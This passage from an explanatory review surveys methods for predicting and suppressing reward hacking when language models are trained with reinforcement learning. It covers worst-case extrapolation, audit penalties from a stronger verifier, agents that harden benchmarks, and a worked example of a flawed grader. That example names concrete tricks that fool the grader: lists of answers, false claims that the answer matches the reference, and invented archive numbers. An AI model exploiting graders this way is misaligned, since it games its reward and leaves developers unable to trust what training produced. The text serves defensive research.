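where p is the highest probability expected among n prompts. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of p by a constant. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the exploit, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so the constant is 1.5:

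| Prompts | Base-10 logarithm of p | Chance on the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

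The method relies on the model staying fixed and on new prompts being of the same kind as the old ones, but reinforcement learning changes the model with every update. The method could help a developer judge where a known exploit is likely to appear early in a run, but it can't forecast whether training will then make the exploit common.

### The average push on hacks

When a developer plans to check some outputs with a better verifier, it is useful to predict whether the checks will be enough to suppress hacking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, train models with a cheap verifier and use a stronger one to check a limited share of the outputs that the cheap one accepts. They penalize any hack the stronger verifier catches.

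Before a run, they calculate the average push on hacks by adding up the advantages of all the hacks in each group and dividing by the group size. Suppose a group of eight contains two accepted hacks with a reward of 1 and six failures with a reward of 0. Each hack is 0.75 above the mean, so the push is 2 × 0.75 / 8, or about +0.19. If the strong verifier catches both hacks and changes their rewards to −1, the push becomes −0.19. (This version leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

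Li and colleagues measured the push on about 1,000 prompts. A negative average predicted that hacks would fall below 2% of outputs by the end of a 40-step run, and a positive average predicted that they would stay at 10% or more. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with predictions registered in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%.

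The size of the push was a poor predictor of how common hacks would be. In one experiment, a way of choosing which outputs to check made the push more negative, but 48% of outputs were still hacks, compared with 31% under the method it was meant to improve on. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the sign test with a simpler rule, so it is unclear how much of the test's success depends on this particular calculation.

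The test is much less informative without penalties. When the verifier gives every accepted output the same top reward, an accepted hack can never score below its group's average, so the push can't be negative. The sign would then predict lasting hacking even for a run with only five junk answers in 76,800 outputs. Li and colleagues' main runs also started from models that already hacked about a quarter of the time, so their results are evidence about whether a remedy will work rather than whether a policy will discover a loophole.

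An accepted hack gains most on tasks where few other outputs in its group pass, so Li and colleagues tried checking those groups first. On programming problems, this nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three repeats. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and the same share of accepted outputs checked, left hacks at 36–52%.

### Exploits missing from the list

Most of these methods require someone to have recognized the exploit beforehand. Lyu and colleagues' exposure scores covered 14 kinds of junk answer, and Ray's fuzzer made only the kinds of change Ray had programmed. Jones and colleagues must name the behaviour before they can measure its probability.

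SimHack needs a hack detector and earlier runs in which hacks spread. If an unfamiliar exploit appeared in those runs, the detector might label it "other", and SimHack doesn't model how "other" outputs influence later behaviour. An exploit that only the larger model can find would be missing from the small model's runs. Even a known hack is a problem if the model never produced it on a given prompt, because SimHack then replaces the observed rate of zero with a small assumed probability.

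Li and colleagues use a strong verifier that checks whether the answer is right, however the model produced it, so they don't need a list. But their method requires a model that already hacks, and they assume that the verifier has no blind spots.

AI agents can also search for exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one agent attacks a benchmark and another repairs the flaws the attacker finds. The attacker can read the verifier's code, which reveals exploits that trial and error misses.

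The researchers then tested the repaired benchmarks on exploits that people had already reported. The exploits' success rate fell from 62% to zero on KernelBench, a coding benchmark, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Automated search can therefore cover much more than the designers' own list in one setting and still miss most of the known problems in another.

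*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using such agents before a large training run. The developers repeatedly searched their environments for exploits, fixed the ones they found, and kept checking for hacks during training. Detected hacking stayed below 2% of attempts for both of their models, but with about 25,000 attempts per step, a rate just under 2% could still mean almost 500 hacks per step. The developers also removed the reward from confirmed hacks on some coding tasks, so the search before training may not fully explain the low rate. The developers of Avalon-M1 also audited their environments before training, and still merged 305 fixes during the run.

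### Auditing an imagined grader

Suppose a developer wants to train a small model to answer history questions, with a language model grading each answer against a reference. The run will have 300 steps, each with eight answers to 32 questions. Unknown to the developer, the grader has three flaws:

| What the grader wrongly accepts | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of possible answers instead of one | 3% | 50% | 3.84 |
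| A claim that the answer matches the reference | 0.02% | 80% | 0.04 |
| A wrong answer with an invented archive number | 1 in a million | 100% | 0.0003 |

The developer first fuzzes the grader with lists and false claims, two kinds of answer that graders have wrongly accepted before. The false claims look more dangerous because the grader accepts them more often. Nobody thought to include the archive numbers, so they aren't tested.

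Next, the developer samples 4,000 answers from the starting model. About 120 are lists, and probably no more than one or two are false claims. Based on exposure, the developer would now expect lists to be the first exploit. If the grader accepts 30% of all answers to hard questions and 60% of those to easy ones, lists should become more common only on the hard questions, where their 50% acceptance rate is above average.

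Lyu and colleagues' formula would put the onset near step 70, but this is only a rough guess because the formula's constants came from a different task. The developer could get a better estimate by training a smaller model several times and fitting SimHack to the results. This would also help the developer choose the order of the questions, provided the smaller model learned to give lists. SimHack would not provide any information about archive numbers.

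Fine-tuning on false claims might show that the model learns them quickly, but this could cause needless alarm because the planned run would contain only about 15 such claims at the starting rate. Extrapolation could identify the questions most likely to produce these claims if the developer specifies the exact wording.

The developer also considers paying a historian to check a third of the accepted answers and penalizing any that are wrong. Li and colleagues' sign test could help predict whether these penalties would suppress lists. But lists that fool the grader make up only 1.5% of the starting model's answers, far below the hacking rates at which they tested it.

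None of these forecasts would predict the archive numbers. An agent told to fool the grader might find them, and at the starting rate the policy has about a 7% chance of producing one during the run. If they began to spread, the historian could recognize the answers as wrong without knowing about the trick, but might not see one in time. If archive numbers made up 1% of accepted answers, a random check of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time.
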